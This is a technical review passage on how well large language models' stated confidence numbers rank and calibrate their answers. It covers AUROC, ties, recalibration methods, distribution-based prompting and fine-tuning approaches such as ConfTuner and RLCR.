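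Comparing numbers from different models is even riskier. Suppose one model states 100% for a correct answer and 95% for a wrong one, and another states 90% for a correct answer and 70% for a wrong one. Each model ranks its own correct answer above its wrong one, but when all four answers are ranked together, the second model's correct answer falls below the first model's wrong one, and the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.75. Such differences are realistic, since in earlier tests Gemini 3.1 Pro most often stated 100 and GPT-5.2 most often stated 95. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence in 15 frontier models and found that accuracy and calibration diverged substantially across model families, and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

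Changing the prompt can change how questions rank by confidence, even within one model. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave five small Qwen2.5 models 3,000 questions each and measured confidence in three formats. The first asked for a number from 0 to 100, the second asked for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the third had the model either answer or pass, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. The researchers had decided in advance that the formats should have Spearman correlations of at least 0.60 with one another, but the correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and the decision to answer, and 0.25 between labels and the decision.

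In the third format, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains from answering whenever

$$p - 2(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A model with a 90% chance of being right should therefore never pass. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those. The formats disagree partly because so many of the stated numbers are near the top of the scale, which leaves little ranking for the other formats to match. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

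### Is the top candidate the right one?

The most direct way to test the order within a list is to check whether the candidate with the highest number is correct. Zhang and colleagues did this to check that verbalized sampling doesn't reduce accuracy. They had nine models list five candidate answers, with probabilities, to each of 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On average, the top candidate was right on 32.9% of the questions, and at least one of the five was right on 44.8%.

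When a list of five candidates included a correct answer, the top candidate was correct about 73% of the time. That is clearly better than picking at random, which would have succeeded 20% of the time if each such list had a single correct answer.

It is less clear that the result is due to the stated numbers. Zhang and colleagues define the top candidate as the one with the highest probability "(or first)". They may have used position only for lists that had no numbers. Even then, if models tend to write their best guess first and give it the largest number, ranking by position and ranking by number would give almost the same order.

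Most of the useful order is present even when models aren't asked for probabilities. In the lists without probabilities, the first candidate was right on 31.3% of the questions and some candidate was right on 43.8%, so the first was right in about 71% of the lists that had a correct answer. The figure for lists with probabilities was 73%. It was higher with probabilities than without for six of the nine models, with the largest gain for Qwen3-235B (from 56% to 77%), and lower for the other three.

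Researchers could separate the two by looking only at lists in which the first candidate doesn't have the highest number. They could also shuffle the candidates before asking for the numbers.

### Do higher weights go to better estimates?

Jhang's experiment, in which models judge a hypothesis about an everyday scene before and after learning a new fact, tests the order within a list without an answer key. Each hypothesis comes with one fact that makes it more likely and one that makes it less likely, and the model never sees its earlier estimates. If $p_S$ is its estimate after the strengthening fact and $p_W$ its estimate after the weakening one, Jhang's measure of movement is

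$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_S - p_W)$$

This is the average movement in the right direction over the two facts. The estimate without either fact cancels out.

For six of the models, the table gives the movement of a single estimate, in percentage points. The other columns give how much more or less the results moved when the model wrote five weighted estimates instead:

| Model | Single estimate | Plain average | Weighted average | Top-weighted estimate |
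|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | −4.7 | −3.7 | −2.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | −3.1 | −2.5 | −2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | −5.9 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | −10.3 | −7.9 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | −13.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |

The top-weighted estimate moved the most and the plain average the least in all 15 model configurations except OLMo-2, whose weights summed to roughly 1 in fewer than 30% of its replies. Jhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results, and for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, the differences are small compared with the uncertainty.

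Still, the order of the weights carries some information. One scene shows an older woman at a computer, and the new fact that she is standing at a counter in an Apple store should lower the probability. One Gemma model's top-weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, and its weighted average fell from 49.6% to 32.5%. But its plain average rose from 20% to 37%, because the model had also listed less likely possibilities, such as that she had brought in her own laptop for repair, and a plain average counts these as much as the main one.

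A larger movement can still be less accurate. If a fact should raise a probability from 60% to 70%, a model that raises it to 95% is further off than one that leaves it at 60%.

A smaller test by Jhang, with 30 scenes and two OpenAI models, shows that estimates can move less without being ordered less well. Here AUROC is the chance that a strengthening fact raises the estimate more than a weakening fact does. When GPT-4o mini reasoned for a few sentences before giving a single estimate, its estimates moved less than without reasoning, but the AUROC rose from 0.906 to 0.919. Asking for five weighted estimates lowered it to 0.855. For GPT-4.1 mini, the AUROC was 0.863 with a single estimate, 0.920 with reasoning, and 0.863 with weighted estimates. With so few scenes, the small differences may be noise, but there is no sign that the weighted format improved the order.

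An estimate's position in the list could also affect its weight. In a list from Claude Sonnet 5.5 that Jhang prints in full, the weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10, so the earlier estimates have the higher weights. The weights rank several estimates of one probability rather than rival answers to a question, so they are only indirect evidence about lists of candidate answers.

The experiment also suggests roughly how far apart two numbers must be for their order to be reliable. When Jhang repeated the same prompt, Qwen3 8B's single estimate changed by 9.6 points on average and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 2.3. If Qwen3 8B states 75% for one hypothesis and 70% for another, their order could easily reverse on a second run.

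### Sorting answers to different questions

Most published tests of ranking are of this kind, and their results vary widely. In the tests described above, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2 but 0.50 for Gemma 4 31B, which gave nearly every answer a confidence of exactly 100.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested models on sorting texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Stated confidence had an average AUROC over four datasets of 0.661 for Qwen3-32B and 0.691 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Reasoning before the answer made little difference (0.659 and 0.707). Asking for two guesses and using the confidence of the top one helped slightly, with averages of 0.689 and 0.710 without reasoning. At these levels, about a third of the pairs of a correct and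 an incorrect answer are in the wrong order, counting ties as half wrong. The ranking is good enough to decide which answers to check first, but many mistakes will be among the unchecked answers.

One method can be better calibrated than another but rank outputs less well. In the translation study by Marashian and colleagues, verbal labels were consistently better calibrated than stated numbers, but for Llama3-70B the numbers ranked outputs best, with a higher AUROC than any other measure, including the model's token probabilities.

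Ghosh and colleagues show how this can happen by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ of the $N$ answers are in group $k$, $c_k$ is the group's confidence, $a_k$ is its accuracy, and $\bar{a}$ is the overall accuracy. The equation is exact if all the answers in a group have the same confidence. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is high when the groups differ a lot in accuracy, which means the numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on $\bar{a}$.

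They compared stated confidence, in the form of the five labels converted to probabilities, with agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions that had both:

| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence looks better on ECE mostly because its values cluster around the overall accuracy of 28%. After calibration, they never went above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the confidence always equals the overall accuracy and both ECE and resolution are zero. Resolution would be the same if the numbers were in exactly the reverse order, so detecting a reversed ranking requires AUROC or a similar measure.

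Training can also improve the ranking. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports training Gemma 3 4B to state how often ten of its own samples agreed. The trained model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of its token probabilities in a single run. But the training also changed the model's answers, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to tell apart.

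### Ties

Rounding limits how finely stated numbers can rank answers. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found much the same on their other datasets and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen's answers and 96% of Claude's. With a scale from 0 to 9, that share rose to 99% for both models.

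Ties put a ceiling on AUROC. If a share $t$ of the correct-wrong pairs are tied, each earns half a point, so even with every other pair in the right order the score can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{t}{2}$$

If a model states 95% confidence for half of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, a quarter of the correct-wrong pairs are tied, and the AUROC can be at most 0.875.

Ties also limit the choice of cut-offs, because answers with the same stated number must be accepted or rejected together. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers left an accuracy of 97.9% among the rest. The next possible cut-off rejected 39.7% and left an accuracy of 98.7%. A user who wanted at least 98% would therefore have to reject about 140 more answers, even though the first cut-off was only 0.1 percentage points short.

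A user who breaks ties at random can reject fewer answers. Based on the published figures, about 95% of those 140 tied answers were right. If the user rejected them in random order, the remaining answers would reach 98% accuracy after about 26% of all answers had been rejected, on average. Random tie-breaking may be fine for deciding which reviews a person should read, but it would be hard to defend if the answers were decisions about people, since two cases with the same number would be treated differently. Where token probabilities are available, weighting the digits by them breaks most of the ties without chance.

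Ties can even change which method wins a comparison. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) is a measure of ranking similar to the AUC in Tian and colleagues' tests. The curve shows accuracy as a user rejects more of the least confident answers, and by convention it ends at 100% when no answers are left. With many distinct scores, the curve has a point for almost every rejection rate. With only a handful, most of the curve lies between points, and the researcher has to decide how to fill the gaps. *Linear interpolation* joins the points with straight lines, as though accuracy improved steadily from one cut-off to the next. *Stepwise interpolation* keeps accuracy flat until the next cut-off that a user could choose.

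If a model states 90% for every answer and is right 60% of the time, its numbers don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected has only two points, 60% with nothing rejected and 100% with everything rejected. Connecting them with a straight line gives an area of 0.80, while a step gives 0.60. A random score with no ties would also get about 0.60, so the straight line gives the model a higher area only because its scores are tied.

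Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated AUARC both ways for Qwen3-32B. These are the averages over their four datasets:

| Confidence score | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four runs | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 |
| One stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 |
| Top one of two stated guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 |
| Average stated confidence over four runs | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 |
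| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 |

Agreement among four runs ranks first when the points on the curve are joined by straight lines and last when they are joined by steps, because it can take only a few values and so its curve is almost all interpolation. Token probability hardly ever has ties, so its score is the same either way, but switching to steps moves it from last place to third because the other methods' scores fall.

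Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation, which is correct for fixed cut-offs. With random tie-breaking, the true curve lies between the stepwise curve and the straight-line one, because accuracy rises as a user rejects more of a tied group, but more slowly at first than a straight line implies. Once only the top-scoring group remains, random rejection doesn't improve accuracy, so the straight line's rise to 100% comes entirely from the interpolation.

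Even with steps, one stated confidence is better than token probability on only one of the two metrics, AUARC and AUROC. AUARC also rises when a method's answers are more accurate, and the two methods use different prompts, which may have changed the answers as well as the scores. Rankings are therefore hard to compare without knowing each method's accuracy, the number of distinct values and how ties were treated.

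If only the order matters, a model doesn't need to write any numbers. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) proposes showing a model two questions with its answers, asking which one it is more confident it answered correctly, and combining many such comparisons into a ranking. This avoids the model's tendency to write 95%, and a comparison may be easier than deciding between 85% and 90%. But comparing every pair of 100 questions would take 4,950 prompts, and the result ranks each answer only relative to the others in the batch.

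### What a ranking can't be used for

Many decisions depend on how likely an answer is to be right, not only on how it ranks. In the answer-or-pass format described above, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. A ranking can put one answer ahead of another without showing whether their chances of being right are near 90% or near 30%. A rule such as "accept no more than a 5% risk of error" also requires the actual probabilities, as does any calculation of expected gains and losses.

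Someone with a sample of marked answers can find the number above which a particular model is right often enough, and use it as a cut-off without treating it as a probability. Plaut and colleagues did this for token probabilities with just 20 questions. The cut-off depends on the questions staying similar. If they become harder, the share of errors above the cut-off may double even if the order is still right.

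Sampling weights are a harder case because they depend on the sizes of the probabilities as well as their order. Squaring probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The order is the same, but a simulation that used the second set would choose the first option about a third more often. If the sizes are unreliable, equal weights can be safer, as they were for all nine models in Zhang and colleagues' donation experiment.

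A ranking loses useful information when a model's stated numbers are calibrated. The difference between 0.99 and 0.55 then means far more than the difference between 0.56 and 0.55, but a ranking treats them alike. Keeping only the order is therefore too cautious for a user who has checked that model's calibration on the same kind of question and with the same prompt.

Without such a check, it is safer to read the numbers given to answers to different questions as a ranking than as probabilities, because a ranking requires less. If the answers at 90% are right 90% of the time and the answers at 70% are right 70% of the time, the groups are in the right order, but they can also be in the right order when every number is wrong. For several answers to the same question, even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the right order, as the example of the easy and hard questions shows.

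## Can stated numbers be turned into usable probabilities?

*Recalibration* can turn stated numbers into usable probabilities. Someone marks a sample of the model's answers as right or wrong, works out how often the answers at each stated number were right, and uses those rates in place of the numbers. The marked answers have to come from the same model, prompt and kind of question as the new ones, because the accuracy of answers given at a stated 90% can change when any of these changes.

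### Fitting a correction

Suppose that a model states only four different numbers over 100 marked answers. The last two columns show what two standard corrections would put in their place:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| 80% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 30 | 14 | 47% | 50% | 56% |
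| 95% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 70% | 68% |

*Isotonic regression* fits the outcomes as closely as it can with steps that never go down. The answers at 80% were right more often than those at 90%, so it merges the two groups and gives both their combined accuracy, 25 out of 50. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve to the stated confidence $c$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

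The best fit here has $a = 0.67$ and $b = -1.24$. As long as $a$ is positive, a higher stated number gets a higher corrected one.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't break ties. The 40 answers in the 95% group, 28 right and 12 wrong, all get the same new number. The 80% group was right more often than the 90% group, but neither method can rank it higher. Isotonic regression ties the two groups, and Platt scaling keeps them in the wrong order. With groups this small, the reversal could easily be chance, which is a good reason not to act on it. Platt scaling leaves the AUROC at 0.641. Isotonic regression raises it to 0.652, but only because a tie counts for more than a reversed pair.

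Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on school science and on common misconceptions, and each correction used 200 marked questions from the same task. Both corrections lowered the ECE in 21 of the 22 model-task combinations, and the exception was already well calibrated. Platt scaling kept every distinct confidence level, while isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 levels into 5.3.

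Recalibrated probabilities can have a low ECE and still barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 3 1B on the science questions, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so the corrected probabilities can be little more than an estimate of about 25% for every answer.

A third correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the log-odds by a number $T$ and has no $b$, so it can't move a probability from above 50% to below it. If a model always states more than 50% and is right 22% of the time, its ECE will stay above 0.28 at any temperature. Eight of Shen's 22 combinations ended up close to a lower limit of this kind.

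Shen also asked when the marked questions could guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the error rate for answers above a cut-off was within a given limit. This was possible for only three of the 22 combinations at a limit of 20%, and for none at 10%, partly because the sample was small. With 20 possible cut-offs to choose from, guaranteeing at most 10% errors takes at least 57 marked answers above the cut-off, even if all of them are correct.

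An approximate correction needs fewer labels than that. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, 50 labeled examples substantially reduced the calibration error of token-based scores. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of black-box models, used about 100 labeled examples to cut the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 in tests that held out whole subject areas. Adding the model's own stated confidence didn't consistently improve the result.

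Applying a correction to another task is riskier. In Shen's tests, the best temperature for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no change, and 8.94 on the misconceptions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) likewise describes fitted temperatures as specific to the dataset they were fitted on. Within one kind of task, however, recalibration lets a user choose between models, which a ranking can't do. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out that calibrated numbers from different models are comparable, so the user can send each question to whichever model is more likely to get it right.

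### Rescaling a stated distribution

Correcting a whole list of probabilities is harder. Temperature scaling normally adjusts *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities with the softmax formula. A chatbot that writes "sadness 0.80, joy 0.05" doesn't provide such scores, and may not have used any to produce those numbers.

Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, show what goes wrong if someone treats the stated probabilities as logits. The softmax formula then runs on numbers that are already probabilities, and flattens them. For $K$ labels, no result can be higher than

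$$\frac{e}{K - 1 + e}$$

A stated probability of 100% becomes 73% with two labels and 4.4% with 60. The conversion also makes the fitted temperature misleading. On film reviews, where the stated numbers were overconfident, it gave a temperature of 0.31, which would normally correct an underconfident model.

Their solution is to take logarithms first. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of label $i$, they use $z_i = \log p_i + k$ as a substitute for the logit, where $k$ is any constant, and then apply the temperature:

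$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The constant can't be recovered, but this doesn't matter because it cancels. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives the same identity for ordinary classifiers, where temperature scaling has the same effect on log-probabilities as on logits. The formula also makes the results sum to 1 when the stated numbers don't.

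For example, if a model gives sadness 0.80, four other emotions 0.05 each, and surprise 0, a direct softmax would reduce sadness to 0.30. The corrected method with a temperature of 1.26 gives sadness 0.69 and the four others 0.08 each. The method can't raise a stated probability of zero, so surprise stays at 0 at any temperature.

The researchers fitted one temperature for each model and dataset, using between about 2,000 and 5,000 labelled examples. These are the ECEs before and after:

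| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.034 → 0.018 |
| Emotions, 6 labels | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.169 → 0.049 |
| Requests to a voice assistant, 60 labels | 0.145 → 0.072 | 0.111 → 0.078 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

The ECE fell every time, but for Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, the average negative log-probability of the correct label, a proper scoring rule, worsened from 2.11 to 2.30. No single correction would have worked for both film reviews and requests, because the same model needed a temperature of 0.64 on film reviews, where its numbers were too moderate, and 1.67 on requests, where they were too extreme.

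Later work mostly applies the idea to single numbers. Shen's temperature scaling starts from the log-odds of a stated confidence. It is the same method with "right" and "wrong" as the two labels. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) starts from a distribution of confidence scores for one response and corrects only its mean. Platt scaling corrected the mean more reliably than temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

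### Asking for every answer at once

Other methods change what the model has to write. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) have a model reason about a question, list all the possible answers, and give each a probability of being correct, with the probabilities summing to 1. If there are too many possible answers to list, a "None of the above" entry gets the remaining probability. The answer with the highest probability becomes the model's answer. The lists resemble those in verbalized sampling, but their numbers are probabilities that each answer is correct rather than that the model would write it.

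The table compares this with a single stated confidence and with the top one of two stated guesses. The multiple-choice figures cover three datasets, and the open-question figures cover two.

| Model and task | ECE: single / two guesses / distribution | AUROC: single / two guesses / distribution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | 0.263 / 0.178 / 0.136 | 0.648 / 0.734 / 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open questions | 0.277 / 0.186 / 0.100 | 0.679 / 0.705 / 0.718 |
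| Qwen3 4B, multiple choice | 0.425 / 0.393 / 0.202 | 0.658 / 0.655 / 0.670 |
| Qwen3 4B, open questions | 0.630 / 0.570 / 0.331 | 0.645 / 0.640 / 0.681 |

For the small model, the distribution halves the ECE but barely improves the ranking. This would be expected if most of the benefit came from the fixed total forcing the numbers down. The researchers tested this by no longer requiring the model's numbers to add up to a fixed total and dividing each number by their sum themselves. The ECE was then lower than with the model's own distribution in three of the four rows above, and slightly higher for GPT-4.1 on open questions. But the AUROC was lower in all four, by 0.010 to 0.045, so making the model share out the probability itself does seem to improve the ranking more than rescaling its numbers afterward.

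The method fails when a model has only one candidate answer. Working through a proof step by step doesn't usually produce four rival answers. On olympiad maths problems, Qwen3 4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% with a single stated confidence to 67.0% with a distribution, and its AUROC fell from 0.741 to 0.653. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 74.0% and 0.775.

### Comparing an answer with invented rivals

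*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* takes almost the opposite view of lists. A model that doesn't know when someone was born may state 60% for 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% for 1990. The total above 100% is a useful warning sign, but a model that sees all the candidates together can hide it by using simple arithmetic to make the numbers add up. The paper attributes the inflated numbers to *suggestibility*: when a model knows little about a claim, seeing it in the prompt makes the claim seem more likely.

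The method, called DINCO, therefore asks about each candidate separately:

1. The model answers the question and invents several rival answers.
2. It gives its confidence in each one in a separate prompt.
3. A small language-inference model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer.
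4. The program divides the confidence in the original answer, $s_0$, by the weighted total:

$$\frac{s_0}{\max\bigl(1,\; s_0 + \sum_i w_i s_i\bigr)}$$

5. It averages the result with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

Step 4 normalises the numbers as described earlier, but the program treats any total below 1 as 1, so this step never raises a number.

In most of the paper's tests, the "confidence" in step 2 is the token probability of "Yes" when the model judges a claim, not a number it writes. This makes a big difference, as the results on SimpleQA show. Each method used a budget of about ten calls:

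| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE / AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Several guesses with stated confidence, in one list | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.535 / 0.566 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.170 / 0.748 |
| DINCO with stated numbers | 0.161 / 0.605 | 0.079 / 0.697 |
| DINCO with token probabilities | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.088 / 0.762 |

When DINCO uses only stated numbers, it is better calibrated than sampling but ranks answers less well. Someone who needs a ranking and has no token probabilities would do better to count samples.

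Step 3 is also essential. For Qwen3 8B on trivia, dividing by the total without the language-inference model gave an ECE of 0.358, worse than the 0.240 of the uncorrected confidence. Without the language-inference model, "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" would count as competing answers.

In the same paper, the answer Qwen3 8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be correct for only 592 of 1,000 questions. This is why DINCO uses both signals. But an equal mix isn't always best. For Qwen3 1.7B, step 4 alone had an ECE of 0.084, and averaging it with the samples raised the ECE to 0.177.

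### Weighting the digits

The method by Merdjanovska and colleagues deals with ties. When a model writes "95", it had some probability of writing other digits instead. Their formula averages over the alternatives:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) \;+\; \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The score is 87 + 4 = 91. A second answer that got "95" with a nearly certain 9 would score higher, so the two would no longer tie. The calculation is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit assume that the model has already written a 9. The formula also doesn't cover a stated 100, which has three digits.

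Digit weighting raised the number of distinct values from Qwen3-32B from a handful to at least 630 on every dataset. To reach 98% accuracy on film-review sentences, a user had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But the average AUROC over four datasets rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE hardly moved, from 0.235 to 0.234. The small change in ECE makes sense, because the score is roughly the average number the model would write if it rated the same answer many times, and an overconfident model's average is too high. Digit weighting gives recalibration more levels to work with but can't replace it. The method also requires token probabilities.

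### Training towards correctness

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, fine-tune a model to state better numbers. The model answers a question and gets as far as the confidence figure. The program reads the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible figure $i$ from 0 to 100, and checks whether the answer was right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$). The loss is

$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

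For a wrong answer, the loss is 0.74 if the model would write 95 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3, and 0.04 if it would always write 20.

Nobody has to tell the model the true chance $\eta$ that its answer is right. The expected squared error of stating $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - s)^2\bigr] = (s - \eta)^2 + \eta(1 - \eta)$$

Only the first term depends on $s$, so always writing the figure closest to $\eta$ gives the lowest expected loss. A perfectly trained model would therefore put all its probability on that figure, and weighting the digits would add nothing.

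Training on 2,000 questions lowered the average ECE over five datasets from 0.277 to 0.108 for a Llama model, from 0.378 to 0.287 for a Qwen model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Ministral model, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their average AUROCs, which had ranged from 0.52 to 0.62, rose to between 0.67 and 0.69. The higher AUROCs are better evidence that the models learned something than the lower ECEs, which a simple Platt correction could also have produced.

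Some results were still poor. Qwen's ECE was still 0.421 on HotpotQA, the dataset it was trained on, and Ministral's AUROC on StrategyQA stayed near chance at 0.515. The researchers also trained the Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, so this is another case in which an outside model's ratings separated correct from incorrect answers at least as well as the model's own.

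Reinforcement learning can train a model's answer and its stated probability together. One method, RLCR, uses the reward $y - (s - y)^2$, where $s$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer stated with full confidence gains a point if right and loses a point if wrong. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that this rewards calibration when many users need a ranking. Their own reward adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, with larger gains and losses for answers that rank higher by stated confidence within their batch. The resulting numbers are meant for ranking answers, and the reward does not train the model to be right 80% of the time when it states 80%.

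### Training on a model's own samples

Whether training on repeated samples teaches a model to report its own output distribution depends on what the researchers count. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the training target is the share of ten samples that match the most common answer. If six of the ten agree, the model learns to state 0.6, whether or not the six are right.

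*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, based its targets on correctness, despite its title. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and counted how many were correct. The target confidence was 5% if none were correct and 95% if all ten were. The model is therefore trained to state 5% when it gives the same wrong answer all ten times, even though its answers are perfectly consistent.

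The experiment trained the model only on questions where the most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, almost all with a target near 95%, so the model learned to state 95% for nearly everything. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The experiment stopped there, as the preregistered rules required.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, and the AUROC rose to the 0.774 mentioned earlier. Shuffling the same targets among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the model hadn't just picked up a format. But accuracy still fell, to 49.7%, and the model now stated almost only 5% or 95%. Its answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time. Replacing the two numbers with 77% and 22% would fix the calibration, but answers given the same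 number would still be tied.

The paper reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves and treats this as what a user could get by running the model ten times. This comparison is invalid because the figure depends on counting correct samples, which requires the answer key. Users who need a confidence score don't have the key, so they can only count how many samples agree.

*Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) combines the two ideas. It samples answers, calibrates their frequencies against known answers, and trains the model to state the result in words such as "very high confidence". The targets of all these methods differ in ways that their names don't make obvious:

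| Method | What the stated number should match | Needs an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner and RLCR | Whether this answer is correct | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues' ranking reward | The order of right and wrong answers | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B study | The share of ten samples that are correct | Yes |
| *Uncertainty Distillation* | Sampled frequency, calibrated to correctness | Yes |
| Training on agreement | The share of ten samples that agree | No |

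### When to sample instead

Running a model repeatedly is usually the best way to find out how often it gives an answer. Only the last method in the table trains a model to report that frequency.

Sampling helps predict correctness mainly for short factual answers. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, agreement among samples ranked answers much better than any method that used only stated numbers. Sampling helps much less when the model chooses from a few labels, because it may choose the same one every time. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, agreement among four runs took four times as much compute as a plain answer and still ranked answers less well than a single stated confidence. Averaging the stated confidence over four runs took 6.8 times as much compute as a plain answer and did no better on AUARC than weighting the digits, which took 1.7 times as much.

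Drawing more samples soon stops helping. On trivia questions with Qwen3 8B, confidence estimates from 100 samples were less well calibrated than those from DINCO with five samples and five rival answers, and took 7.6 times as much computation. Asking for more information in each response can work better. Wang, Ma and Liu drew up to 16 responses to each exam question and added up the probabilities stated for each answer. When each response gave a full distribution over the answers, this method matched the strongest alternative's best Brier score with about a sixth of the computation. It did worse than counting the answers when each response stated only a single confidence.

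The best method also depends on the number of questions. ConfTuner's training took four minutes on four graphics processors, and afterwards each answer needs only one run. If a company handles a million similar questions and can mark 2,000 of them, training or recalibration takes far less computing than sampling every question ten times. Sampling may be the only check for a few unusual questions with no marked examples, though it can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.
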